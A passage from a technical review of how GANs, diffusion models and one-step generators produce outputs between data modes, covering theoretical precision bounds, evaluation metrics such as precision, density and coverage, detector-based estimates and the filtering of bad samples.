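| 2 | 38% | 8% |
| 10 | 63% | 16% |
| 100 | 76% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 29% |

The true minimum for more than two modes is higher, because half-spaces can't divide the latent space into more than two equal parts.

Tanielian and colleagues prove a different bound for this case. When the number of modes is large, and the generator covers a share $\beta$ of them, it is approximately

$$\alpha \le \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon\sqrt{2\log(\beta M)}\right),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{D}{2L}.$$

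Precision therefore falls slowly toward zero as modes are added. The researchers expected the bound to be loose. For $D/L=1$, the full formula guarantees that at least 79% of samples fall outside every mode when there are 1,000 modes, which is close to the value in the table, but only 25% when there are ten.

Tanielian and colleagues trained GANs on two-dimensional toy data to test whether precision falls in practice. With 25 modes at a distance of 27, precision was close to zero. With nine modes at least 9 apart, it rose during training and then leveled off at about 80%. A generator could respond to a larger gap by becoming steeper, but these results suggest that training doesn't make it steep enough to compensate. The generators were steepest where their outputs fell between modes, so the researchers used steepness to reject suspicious samples.

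In *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2023) studied how a generator should divide the latent space to waste as few samples as possible. When the number of modes is at most one more than the number of latent dimensions, the boundaries with the least probability come from a "simplicial cluster". In this arrangement, each mode has one point, the points are all equally far apart, and each latent vector is assigned to the nearest point. The proof that this is nearly the best arrangement for a generator assumes that the modes are equally probable and roughly equally far apart, and that $L$ is large enough.

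Trained GANs come fairly close to this arrangement. A GAN with three latent numbers, trained on three kinds of digit, divided its latent space into three wedges that met near the center. On all ten digits, a linear classifier predicted the digit from the latent vector with 90% accuracy. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy was at most 31%, partly because the classifier that labeled the generated images made errors.

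In a simplicial cluster, all the boundaries pass through the origin, so the most probable latent vector produces an output between modes. Shrinking latent vectors toward the origin therefore makes this kind of generator produce more outputs between modes. With two equal modes, halving every vector has the same effect as doubling $D/L$, which raises the minimum share of outputs in the gap from 8% to 16% when $D/L=0.2$. The truncation trick improved some BigGAN images, but BigGAN receives a class label and doesn't have to cover all the classes from one prior.

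### How steep an exact match would have to be

Modes may also be separated by a region where data are rare but not absent, as with two overlapping Gaussians. A continuous generator can then, in principle, match the data exactly. In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) calculated how steep the generator would have to be to do this.

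The one-dimensional case shows where their result comes from. Let the data be an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $d$ apart. If the generator is increasing, the density of its outputs at $G(z)$ is the prior's density at $z$ divided by the slope $G'(z)$. By symmetry, $z=0$ maps to the midpoint between the means. The prior's density at $z=0$ is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and the data's density at the midpoint is $e^{-d^2/8\sigma^2}/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. To match the data, the generator's slope at $z=0$ must equal the first density divided by the second, which is $\sigma e^{d^2/8\sigma^2}$.

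Salmona and colleagues prove that the same value is a minimum in any number of dimensions:

$$L\ge \sigma\exp\!\left(\frac{d^2}{8\sigma^2}\right).$$

$L$ must be at least $90\sigma$ when the means are $6\sigma$ apart, and at least about $268{,}000\sigma$ when they are $10\sigma$ apart. The minimum is lower when the modes hold unequal shares of the data. For means $6\sigma$ apart, it falls to $6\sigma$ if one mode has only 1% of the data.

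These enormous numbers apply only to a perfect match. When the means are $10\sigma$ apart, the middle $4\sigma$ between them contains about 0.13% of the data's probability. A one-dimensional generator with $L=100\sigma$ can place as little as about 1.6% of its outputs there. That is about twelve times the data's share, but it would be acceptable for many uses, and the generator is about 2,700 times less steep than an exact match requires.

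Salmona and colleagues also bound the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. For two equal modes with nothing between them, this distance is at least $\Phi(D/2L)-1/2$, or 19% for $D/L=1$. Unlike the 38% calculated above, this bound doesn't assume that the generator samples both modes equally. They acknowledge that their bounds are not tight.

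### What GANs, VAEs and diffusion models did with two modes

Salmona and colleagues trained a GAN, a VAE and a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers drawn from two equal Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means at $-m$ and $m$. At $m=10$, the VAE reproduced both modes but put many samples between them. The GAN put few samples between them but missed parts of the data. The diffusion model neither put many samples between the modes nor missed parts of the data.

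The GAN reached a much larger $L$ than the VAE, which explains why it produced fewer samples in the middle region. Both networks put about as few samples there as their values of $L$ allowed, so the bound was close to the actual frequency in this simple setting. As $m$ grew, both soon fell far short of the steepness needed for an exact match.

Limiting the GAN's steepness $L$ to below 1 with spectral normalization, which rescales each layer's weights, made it drop one of the two modes. When a penalty instead steered $L$ toward 5, 15 or 25, the GAN began to produce both modes as $L$ rose, but it also became more prone to mode collapse. Larger or differently connected networks didn't reliably reach a higher $L$.

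The pattern was similar for images. Salmona and colleagues made a training set of about 20,000 noisy copies of two pictures, one of a 3 and one of a 7. The GAN and the VAE failed to reproduce the noisy images. The diffusion model kept the two digits apart but generated them in the wrong proportions. All three models did better on the real 3s and 7s of MNIST, which are less sharply separated.

A diffusion model can separate modes with a fairly smooth network because it applies the network many times. *Cumulative Marginal Matching for One-Step Diffusion* (2026) gives a simple formula for this. Many of these models move a sample along a velocity field, which specifies the direction and speed at each point. If the field has Lipschitz constant $K$, following it for $n$ steps stretches distances by at most

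$$\left(1+\frac{K}{n}\right)^n.$$

For $K=10$, the limit is 11 with one step and about 150 with four, and it approaches about 22,000 as the number of steps grows. Many small steps can therefore produce a very steep map.

### Diffusion models also produce outputs between modes

Later work found that diffusion models have a milder form of the same problem. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) reports that they generate samples between nearby modes, outside the support of the training data. It shows this with one- and two-dimensional Gaussians and uses the effect to explain generated images of hands with extra or missing fingers.

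Two data points at $-a$ and $+a$ show what goes wrong. At each step, the network has to estimate the clean value behind a noisy value $x$. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the best estimate is

$$a\tanh\!\left(\frac{ax}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which has slope $a^2/\sigma^2$ at $x=0$. For $a=2$, the slope is 400 when $\sigma=0.1$ and 40,000 when $\sigma=0.01$. The ideal estimate thus switches ever more abruptly from one point to the other as the noise disappears. A trained network is smoother, and a sample that is close to the switch near the end can finish in between.

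Several results from 2025 and 2026 fit this explanation:

- *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance* (2026) proves that guided diffusion models, which use an extra signal such as a label to steer sampling, end up on the correct support if their estimates are exact and their steps fine enough. Inaccurate estimates or coarse steps can break this guarantee.
- *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* (2025) trained diffusion models on grids of 9, 121, 400 and 900 Gaussians. The fit got worse as modes were added, but it stayed good when the model was told which Gaussian to sample.
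- *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) found that diffusion and flow models consistently overestimate how likely rare events between modes are. In many scientific uses, these events are physically implausible. It recommends mixture density networks, which output the weights and shapes of several separate distributions.

Theory doesn't rule out diffusion models that handle separate modes well. *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions* (2026) extends the statistical theory to well-separated groups. Earlier work excluded such groups by assuming that the data's density never came close to zero on its support. Diffusion models' trouble with separate modes therefore seems to come mainly from errors in the trained networks and from the number of steps, whereas a GAN with a fixed $L$ has a minimum error that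 more data can't remove.

### Do the bounds apply to the newest one-step generators?

Generators from 2026 can match or beat many diffusion models in a single pass. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) reports an FID of 1.61 on ImageNet for a generator that outputs pixels directly, compared with 2.30 for StyleGAN-XL. Its training method teaches the generator to move samples toward real data and away from one another. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports 1.29 for a one-step generator that works on compressed images.

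The bounds apply to these generators as they do to GANs, because a drifting model, as *CoDrift* (2026) describes it, is still a single function that maps noise to a sample. The new training method changes how well the generator uses its steepness, but the generator still has to cross the gap between kinds of data. The low FIDs are not evidence against this, because FID compares only means and covariances, and the ImageNet models receive a class label, so they don't need to bridge different classes.

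It is harder to determine whether $L$ is large enough in these generators. To make a one-step version of a diffusion model, developers train a new network to produce the final result directly. That network can be steeper than a single large step along the old velocity field, which would be limited to a factor of 11 in the example above. *A Quantitative Approximation Framework for Flow Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares the stretching that the original process may need with the amount that a one-step network can provide. The first can exceed the second when the modes are separate and there is little noise. Both numbers are upper bounds, though, so the comparison suggests that the network may fail but doesn't prove it.

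Another route to one-step generation is to make every sample travel in a straight line from noise to data. *One-Shot Generative Flows* (2026) proves that this is impossible when the data has strongly separated modes and training pairs noise and data independently. The proof assumes that the velocity field has a finite Lipschitz constant, and it doesn't rule out one-step generators that learn where a curved path ends.

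*Escaping the Curse of Dimensionality in One-Step Flow-Based Generative Models* (Yakovlev, 2026) gives a statistical guarantee for one-step generators, assuming that the data lie near a low-dimensional surface with Gaussian noise added. This noise gives every region between modes some probability, so the guarantee doesn't contradict the bounds for data with regions of zero probability between modes.

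The effect of an in-between output depends on how well the next stage tolerates it. *Why Do Few-Step Text Latents Fail When Image Latents Work?* (2026) studies generators whose outputs a decoder turns into images or text. An image decoder can turn a slightly wrong output into a slightly wrong picture, but a text decoder has to switch abruptly from one word to another. Methods that worked in a few steps for images had not done so for text without adding randomness during sampling. The paper describes getting around the bound for deterministic generators by adding fresh noise between steps or by committing to a discrete category.

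Fresh Gaussian noise is not equivalent to a discrete choice, because only the discrete choice lets a sampler avoid the gap between kinds of data entirely. Salmona and colleagues show that a diffusion sampler is a continuous function of all its noise inputs. It therefore still places some probability in the gap, although the function can be steep enough to make that probability very small.

### Do real images form separate modes?

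All the bounds with a fixed distance $D$ assume that the data have gaps. Luzi and colleagues consider this obvious for many labeled datasets, since no badger looks like a zebra. They make exceptions for handwritten 1s and 7s, some of which look alike, and for videos, whose frames change gradually even when the action's label changes.

The exception for video weakens the badger example. Someone could film a badger, walk away until it is a speck in a field, and then walk up to a zebra. Every frame would be a realistic photograph, so the set of all possible photographs may be connected even though badgers and zebras are distinct. But a dataset of centered animals contains very few of the intermediate frames, so in practice the important question is how rare they are, as in the Gaussian example.

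Issenhuth and colleagues tried to test separation directly. They described each image with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and grouped the results with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centers. A linear classifier then reached 98.1% accuracy on MNIST, 93.9% on CIFAR10 and 92.7% on STL10, another set of photographs in ten classes.

This is weak evidence of gaps. If the classifier's task was to recover the clusters, as the description suggests, it should succeed on almost any data, because flat boundaries always separate k-means clusters, even when k-means cuts one uniform cloud into pieces. A better test would compare the distances between clusters with the spacing of images inside them.

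In another, more informative experiment, Issenhuth and colleagues trained a conditional GAN with only five latent numbers on CIFAR10 and used its outputs as a new dataset. Each class has at most five dimensions, so a shortage of latent numbers couldn't explain a poor fit. Unconditional GANs trained on this dataset still leveled off at the same precision as on the real CIFAR10. The researchers conclude that the separate classes matter more than the number of dimensions. However, ordinary training errors could produce the same result. Training on one synthetic class at a time would help rule them out.

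Salmona and colleagues consider the question open. They suggest that GANs may do well on faces because face photographs form a single mode, or at least modes that are not well separated.

### How steep are trained generators?

Even if $D$ were known, the minimum would depend on $L$, which is hard to measure in a large network. Comparing random pairs of latent vectors gives a value that is too low, because the steepest places are rare. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers usually gives a value that is far too high. If the value used for $L$ is too high, the formula still gives a valid minimum, but it amounts to hardly any bad outputs. If the value is too low, the calculated minimum can be more than the generator actually produces.

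Both $D$ and $L$ also depend on whether distance is measured between pixels or between image features. The bounds therefore explain why in-between outputs occur and what makes them more common, but for a generator of photographs it is more practical to estimate their frequency from samples.

The assumption of equal sampling is easier to check, and it holds fairly well for some GANs. Issenhuth and colleagues found that each digit made up between 9.2% and 10.9% of a GAN's outputs on MNIST. On CIFAR10, class shares ranged from 8.3% to 11.9%.

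### Labels, several generators and priors with gaps

The connectedness argument fails if the generator can make a discrete choice, the simplest being a class label. The generator covers a separate connected region for each label, so nothing forces it to produce images between a badger and a zebra. Gaps within a class remain, however. Tanielian and colleagues give the ImageNet class "bubble" as an example, because bubbles appear in many different settings, and they found malformed samples in that class even with BigGAN.

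Khayatkhoei and colleagues made the choice without labels by training several generators together. An additional network learns to identify which generator made each image, and the generators are rewarded when it succeeds, which encourages each to cover a different mode. If there are too few generators, some must still cover more than one mode and produce outputs in the gaps between them, while if there are too many, several must share a mode without overlapping, and parts of it go missing.

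On a toy dataset of separate line segments, a GAN with a single generator drew one connected shape through the gaps. Ten generators used equally often also failed. When the model learned how often to use each generator, it stopped using the superfluous ones and the rest covered the segments. Five training runs gave consistent results.

A third option is to change the prior. A mixture of Gaussians has several centers, so the generator can place the gaps between them. The prior's support is still connected, but the region between the centers can be very improbable. With $D/L=2$, a single Gaussian puts at least 68% of samples in the gap. An equal mixture centered at −5 and +5 along one latent direction puts only about 0.003% of samples in the middle region of width 2.

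Luzi and colleagues show that a basic conditional GAN is a collection of generators that share all their weights except the offsets added in the first layer, and that a GAN with a mixture prior is a collection of generators that share everything after a first linear layer. On CIFAR10, their collections did better than a single GAN, even with fewer total weights.

In other comparisons, the gains on real images were small. The table below shows precision and recall in percent. Tanielian and colleagues ran the tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and Issenhuth and colleagues ran the others. The last column gives results for Issenhuth and colleagues' method, which discards latent vectors near the boundaries of a simplicial cluster during training so that the prior has gaps.

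| Data | Single generator | Gaussian-mixture prior | Several generators | Prior with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.2 / 93.7 | 89.0 / 93.6 | 93.4 / 92.3 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3 / 88.2 | 88.5 / 85.3 | 87.4 / 88.1 | – |
| CIFAR10 | 72.8 / 62.6 | 74.6 / 58.6 | – | 74.9 / 59.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.2 / 63.1 | 63.5 / 62.2 | – | 65.6 / 61.5 |
| STL10 | 75.7 / 60.1 | 76.0 / 60.2 | – | 77.8 / 60.1 |

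The best method in each row raised precision by 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points but usually lowered recall. On CIFAR10, a quarter of the outputs still counted as outside the data. If gaps between modes had caused most of these failures, removing the need to cross those gaps should have helped more. The new priors may not have matched the actual modes, but many of the bad outputs probably have another cause, such as the generator drawing a recognizable kind of object badly.

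## Measuring how often outputs fall outside the data

The theoretical limits on precision are hard to apply to a large network, so people estimate the share of bad outputs from samples. Most papers on image generators report FID, but FID can't provide this estimate.

### Why FID can't answer the question

FID treats the features of the real and generated images as two Gaussian distributions, with means $\mu_r, \mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r, \Sigma_g$, and computes

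$$\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

Suppose the real data are the numbers −1 and +1 in equal shares, with mean 0 and variance 1. A generator that outputs standard Gaussian numbers has the same mean and variance, so a distance that compares only those two quantities is zero. Yet about 95% of the generator's outputs are more than 0.05 away from both −1 and +1.

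FID also combines poor quality and missing variety in one number. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) compared several versions of StyleGAN trained on faces. Two had almost the same FID, although one produced good images with somewhat reduced variety and nearly all the images from the other were broken. BigGAN had good FIDs for the classes "lemon" and "broccoli" even though it missed much of their variety. Pictures of lemons differ little from one another, so missing some of them hardly changes the mean and covariance.

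### Drawing a ball around each real image

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues estimate precision and recall separately. Their method for precision works as follows:

1. Take equal numbers of real and generated images, normally 50,000 of each.
2. Run every image through VGG-16 and keep the 4,096 numbers from its second fully connected layer. This list of features is the image's embedding.
3. For each real image, find the distance to its $k$-th nearest real neighbor, with $k=3$ as the usual choice. Draw a ball of that radius around the image.
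4. Count the generated images that fall inside at least one ball. Their share is the precision.

Swapping the two sets gives recall, the share of real images that fall inside a ball around at least one generated image. Together, the balls estimate the support, and they are larger where images are sparse.

In a two-dimensional test with data in five clusters, this method gave the correct precision and recall whether the generator missed clusters or invented new ones. When truncation made StyleGAN's images less varied, precision rose and recall fell, as they should.

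But a single unusual real image can distort the estimate. For example, suppose the real data are the points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, with $k=1$.

| Real point | Distance to nearest neighbor | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 to 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 to 17 |

A generated point at 6 counts as realistic because it falls inside the outlier's ball, although the nearest real point is 3 away. The outlier extends the estimated support from [−1, 4] to [−1, 17].

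Recall has the same weakness, because unusual generated images also get large balls. If the generated set consists only of the points 0 and 10, precision is 100% because both points are real, and recall is 100% because each has a ball of radius 10 that contains all the data. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) shows that two outputs can get these scores on any training set if they are the training images farthest apart. This requires exactly one copy of each image. If a generator produced each one 25,000 times, the balls would have radius zero and recall would be almost zero.

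A perfect generator can also get a low score. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, drew the "real" and "generated" sets from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian and measured a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67. Tanielian and colleagues prove that the precision estimate converges to the true value under conditions that require $k$ to grow with the number of samples, so the proof does not cover a fixed $k=3$.

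The precisions of about 75% that Issenhuth and colleagues measured on CIFAR10 therefore don't show that a quarter of those outputs were bad. Anyone using this method should also compute the precision of held-out real images, with the same number of images and the same $k$. If the held-out images score 80%, a generator's score of 75% is close to the best one could expect.

### Density and coverage

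Naeem and colleagues proposed two replacements. Density counts how many real balls contain each generated image, instead of asking only whether any does. For $N$ real images $x_i$ with balls $B_i$ and $M$ generated images $y_j$,

$$\text{density}=\frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,y_j\in B_i\,].$$

With $k=1$, the point at 6 still scores 1 because it is in one ball. With $k=2$, the five balls run from −2 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3, 1 to 5 and 2 to 18. The point at 6 is in only the last ball, so it scores 1/2, while a point at 1.5 is in the other four and scores 2. An outlier's ball therefore counts for less as $k$ grows.

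Coverage, which replaces recall, is the share of real images whose balls contain at least one generated image. It uses only balls around real images, so a strange output can't create a huge ball that seems to cover everything. When the generated set is 0 and 10 and $k=1$, recall is 100% but coverage is 60%.

Both measures have a known expected value when the real and generated distributions are equal, whatever the distribution or number of dimensions:

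- **Density averages 1.** From any real image, a generated image is equally likely to have any rank among the $N$ distances to it and to the other real images. Its chance of being among the $k$ closest is $k/N$. With $N$ real images, it falls inside $k$ balls on average, and dividing by $k$ gives 1.
- **Coverage averages about $1-1/2^k$** for large sets of equal size. A real image goes uncovered only if its $k$ nearest neighbors in the combined set are all real, and each neighbor is real with probability about one half.

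With $k=5$, the expected coverage is 96.9%. In the test with identical Gaussians, density was 1.06 and coverage was 0.97. A fresh sample therefore fell inside about $k$ balls on average, but about a third of the samples in the precision test fell inside none. In high dimensions, some places lie in many balls and others in none.

Coverage also gave better results on real generators. Naeem and colleagues added StyleGAN's most unusual outputs, which were often distorted, to a set of ordinary ones. Recall rose by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%.

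### Problems that density and coverage leave open

Density has no upper limit, so high scores for good outputs can offset low scores for bad ones in the average. In the example with $k=2$, the generated points 1.5 and 6 have an average density of 1.25, higher than the value expected for a perfect generator. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) also found density unreliable as the number of samples grew, although in theory it should approach 1 when the distributions match.

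Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that all current metrics of fidelity (such as precision) and diversity (such as recall) are flawed. They tested six fidelity metrics and six diversity metrics on simple artificial distributions for which they knew how a good metric should behave. Each fidelity metric received 30 pass-or-fail results. Density had the most passes, with 18, and nearest-neighbor precision had 11. These counts are only a rough guide because the tests differ in importance.

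Every metric failed when the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension and matched in many others. All the metrics use Euclidean distance, and random variation in the matching dimensions outweighs the one real difference. A generator of medical scans that got a single measurement badly wrong could therefore score well.

Many metrics also failed when the real and generated data lay on two separate spherical shells. Let the real points lie at distance $R$ from the center and the generated points at a smaller distance $r$. In high dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so two real points are about $\sqrt{2}\,R$ apart, while a real point and a generated point are only about $\sqrt{R^2+r^2}$ apart. The generated points therefore fall inside the real points' balls, and precision is high even though the shells never touch. If $r$ is larger than $R$, the comparison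 reverses and precision correctly falls. Precision can thus count outputs as realistic even when their features lie closer to the average than those of any real image.

In some high-dimensional tests, density rose to about 200 even though the generated data were wrong. With $k=5$, a point inside all of 1,000 balls would score $1{,}000/5 = 200$.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current metric can establish whether a generator is good in absolute terms, and that metrics can only be used to compare generators. Even for comparisons, they advise checking the effect of dataset size, which still changed many scores at around 10,000 samples. They accept that an imperfect metric can be useful and that real data differ from their tests. But they doubt a metric that fails in simple cases will work in complicated ones, where several of the same problems may occur together.

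*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) tries to fix the lack of an absolute scale. A normalizing flow trained on CIFAR10 had a density of 2.47, which the authors traced to outliers among the real images. Their "clipped density" caps each ball's radius at the median and each output's score at 1. In the example with $k=2$, the median radius is 2, so the outlier's ball shrinks to the interval from 8 to 12. The point at 6 then scores 0 and the point at 1.5 scores 1, for an average of 0.5.

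They then divide by the average score of the real images, each measured against the other real images' balls. That average is 0.6 in the example, so the final score is 0.83 even though one of the two outputs is bad. Using only five real points exaggerates the effect, but the example shows that outputs in the densest part of the data can still hide some bad ones.

Salvy and colleagues also cap the number of generated images that count toward covering each real one, and correct the result so that it falls in proportion to the share of bad samples. With both measures, the best generators scored about 0.4 on CIFAR10 and on faces, 0.7 on bedrooms and 1.0 on ImageNet. They interpret a score of 0.4 as equivalent to a mixture of 40% good samples and 60% bad ones.

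A person wouldn't necessarily reject 60% of the images. In the tests on CIFAR10, the bad samples were images of pure noise, which lie far from every real image, whereas a generator's faults are usually subtler. The best scores also rise with the size of the training set, from 50,000 images for CIFAR10 to 14 million for ImageNet. This may reflect better generators, as Salvy and colleagues suggest, but it also makes comparisons between datasets hard to interpret.

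### The network that computes the features

All of these measures describe embeddings, not images. If the embedding network ignores a fault, no later step can recover it.

For photographs of faces, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got similar results from VGG-16 and Inception-v3, another image classifier. For other kinds of data, the choice of network can change the conclusion. Naeem and colleagues evaluated a DCGAN whose handwritten digits looked good. Its density was 0.047 with a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and 0.491 with a VGG-16 whose weights were random. For a GAN that generated sound, displayed as images of frequency over time, switching from the trained to the random weights raised coverage from 0.020 to 0.653. The generated words were poor in quality but included many different digits, so the higher coverage is more plausible.

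They recommend random networks for data unlike ImageNet photographs. Salvy and colleagues used DINOv2, a newer network trained on unlabeled images, but they consider the choice of embedding an open question. Anyone who generates scans or physics data should test a candidate network by adding known faults to real examples and checking that the score falls.

### Training a classifier to find the difference

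Another approach avoids choosing a distance in advance. Train a classifier on real and generated images, then test it on new images of both kinds. Let $A$ be the set of images that it labels as generated. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on generated and real images, is

$$a=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_g(A)+1-p_{\text{data}}(A)\right],$$

so $p_g(A)-p_{\text{data}}(A)=2a-1$. The total variation distance is the largest such difference for any set, so it must be at least $2a-1$. An accuracy of 50% guarantees nothing, and 95% guarantees a distance of at least 0.9.

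*DRIFT* (Ameta, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) lists results for earlier detectors on images from several GANs, including CycleGAN, which turns one kind of picture into another, and GauGAN, which turns a labeled layout into a photograph. The table below shows the accuracy of three of these detectors. The last row applies the formula to the best accuracy in each column, assuming equal numbers of real and generated test images.

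| Detector | StyleGAN | BigGAN | CycleGAN | GauGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ojha | 89.0% | 90.5% | 87.9% | 89.9% |
| FreqNet | 90.2% | 90.5% | 95.8% | 93.4% |
| NPR | 96.3% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 86.6% |
| Minimum total variation distance | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The true distances are probably larger. On GauGAN images, the Ojha detector had an average precision of 100.0%. Average precision measures how well a detector's scores rank generated images above real ones and is unrelated to a generator's precision. A better threshold would therefore have separated generated images from real ones almost perfectly.

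These figures don't mean that 80% or 90% of the outputs are out of distribution. If 1s make up a tenth of the data, the collapsed generator that produces only flawless 1s has a total variation distance of 0.9 from the data. The best classifier reaches 95% accuracy, even though every output is in distribution. The share of outputs outside the data's support can't exceed the total variation distance, but the classifier gives only a minimum for that distance. Even a very high accuracy therefore doesn't prove that any output lies outside the support.

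A more informative measure is the share of outputs the classifier flags when it flags very few real images. If it flags 90% of outputs and 0.1% of new real images, 90% of outputs lie in a region that contains about 0.1% of the data. Unless the generator has collapsed onto a few images, this is good evidence that most outputs differ from the data in some way.

The difference may still be too small to matter. *Riemannian-Geometric Fingerprints of Generative Models* (Song and Itti, 2025) defines an artifact as the difference between a generated image and its projection onto the surface where real images lie. Its examples include eyes of different colors, which a viewer could notice, and checkerboard patterns and unusual frequency spectra, which may be invisible. A detector can use any of these. A faint checkerboard may not matter in a website portrait, but it could matter in a scientific measurement.

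### How file formats and processing inflate accuracy

A classifier will also use differences that have nothing to do with the generator. Suppose all the real photographs are JPEG files and all the generated images are PNG files. JPEG compression divides an image into 8×8-pixel blocks and rounds off fine detail within each, which leaves a faint grid. A classifier that learns to recognize this grid can reach 100% accuracy, and the formula then gives a distance of 1. That distance is correct for the two sets of files, but most of it may come from the file format. Resizing, cropping and sharpening can have the same effect.

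The remedy is to process both sets identically. Applying the same operation to two distributions can't increase the total variation distance between them, so any remaining accuracy still gives a valid minimum. But saving everything as JPEG is not enough if the real photographs were already JPEGs, because they will then carry traces of being compressed twice. Starting from uncompressed originals is safer.

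A control experiment can reveal leftover differences in how the real and generated images were processed. Researchers take two sets of real images, process one as the real set and the other as the generated set, and train the classifier to tell them apart. If it does better than chance, the processing differs.

The test images must also be new to the classifier. The BigGAN discriminators had memorized their training photographs, so testing them on those photographs would have given a badly misleading result.

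### When a detector finds nothing

Low classifier accuracy is weak evidence that the generator is good, because another classifier might do better. The evidence is especially weak when the classifier is a ready-made detector. Zisman and Shaham (2026) note in *RealStats* that detectors trained on labeled fakes tend to get worse on images from generators they weren't trained on. The owner of a generator can avoid this problem by training the classifier on that generator's own outputs.

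Zisman and Shaham's method needs no generated images for training. It adds slight noise to an image and measures how much several networks' features change. It then compares each measurement with those for a reference set of real images. If $F$ is the share of reference images with a measurement no larger than the test image's, the p-value for that measurement is $2\min(F,1-F)$. The method then combines these p-values into one.

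The test counts both unusually high and unusually low values because one statistic from an earlier detector was higher for real images than for generated ones with one generator, and lower with another. A detector that looked only for high values would have failed on one of the two generators. The p-values are valid only if the reference images come from the same distribution as the real images being tested. If the reference images were holiday photographs, for example, a real X-ray could be mistaken for a generated image.

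Better generators also make detection harder. *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) found that generated images form a separate group in DINOv2's features, but the separation shrinks with newer generators. The paper shows this in a two-dimensional map, which can distort distances, so the map is better evidence that the separation shrinks than of how much it shrinks. The results for StyleGAN and BigGAN, which date from 2018, are therefore a poor guide to how easily a detector would recognize a current model's images.

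### How many outputs to inspect

People can also look at random outputs and count the failures. This works for any fault that they can recognize, and the statistics are simple. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit,

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With no failures in 3,000 draws, the limit is about 0.1%. A few failures raise it only moderately.

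| Failures in 3,000 draws | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 5 | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.57% |

A rate of 0.1% may still be too high, because a service that generates a million images a day would produce 1,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million draws without a failure, which is more than anyone could inspect by eye.

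The limit also holds only if the inspectors catch every failure. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. They should decide what counts as a failure before looking and must not leave out images that seem unrepresentative. The draws must use the same prior and truncation as the finished product.

For a conditional generator, the limit applies only to the mixture of conditions in the sample. Sampling three images from each of 1,000 classes gives 3,000 draws, but three good images of one class are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% for that class.

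Random sampling does not show what a generator will produce when someone chooses its input. Rawat and colleagues inspected a million random outputs, which puts the frequency of their planted image at no more than about three in a million, but anyone who knew the secret input could produce that image every time.

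## Flagging and rejecting individual outputs

Someone who has measured a generator's failure rate still has to decide which images to withhold. A filter scores each output and discards the worst. Four kinds of score are available for GAN images.

| Signal | What it needs | Extra cost per image | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | The generator and the latent vector | About ten more generator passes | Bad outputs in regions where the image changes slowly |
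| Discriminator's score | A discriminator that knows this generator's outputs | One discriminator pass | Faults the discriminator never learned to recognize |
| Distance to real images | Reference images and a network that computes features | One feature pass and a search through the references | Faults that the features ignore |
| Units linked to artifacts | Access to the generator's layers, often with human labels | Almost none | Faults that no listed unit produces |

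The truncation trick has a similar purpose, but it changes the latent vectors the generator receives instead of judging what comes out.

### Rejecting outputs where the generator is steep

Because generators tend to be steepest between modes, Tanielian and colleagues score each output by its Jacobian norm, which measures how fast the output changes when the latent vector moves slightly. The Jacobian $J$ contains the rate of change of every output number with respect to every latent number, and the squared norm is the sum of the squares of these rates. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass per output number, or 12,288 passes for a 64×64 color image. Their method, Jacobian-based truncation, estimates it instead:

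1. Draw a latent vector $z$ from the prior and compute $G(z)$.
2. Draw about ten small random vectors $\varepsilon_i$, whose coordinates are Gaussian with a standard deviation $\sigma$ between 0.0001 and 0.01.
3. Compute $G(z+\varepsilon_i)$ for each one and average the squared change in the output:

$$\lVert J(z)\rVert_F^2 \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert G(z+\varepsilon_i)-G(z)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

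4. Repeat this for many latent vectors and drop a chosen share of the outputs, such as the 20% with the highest scores.

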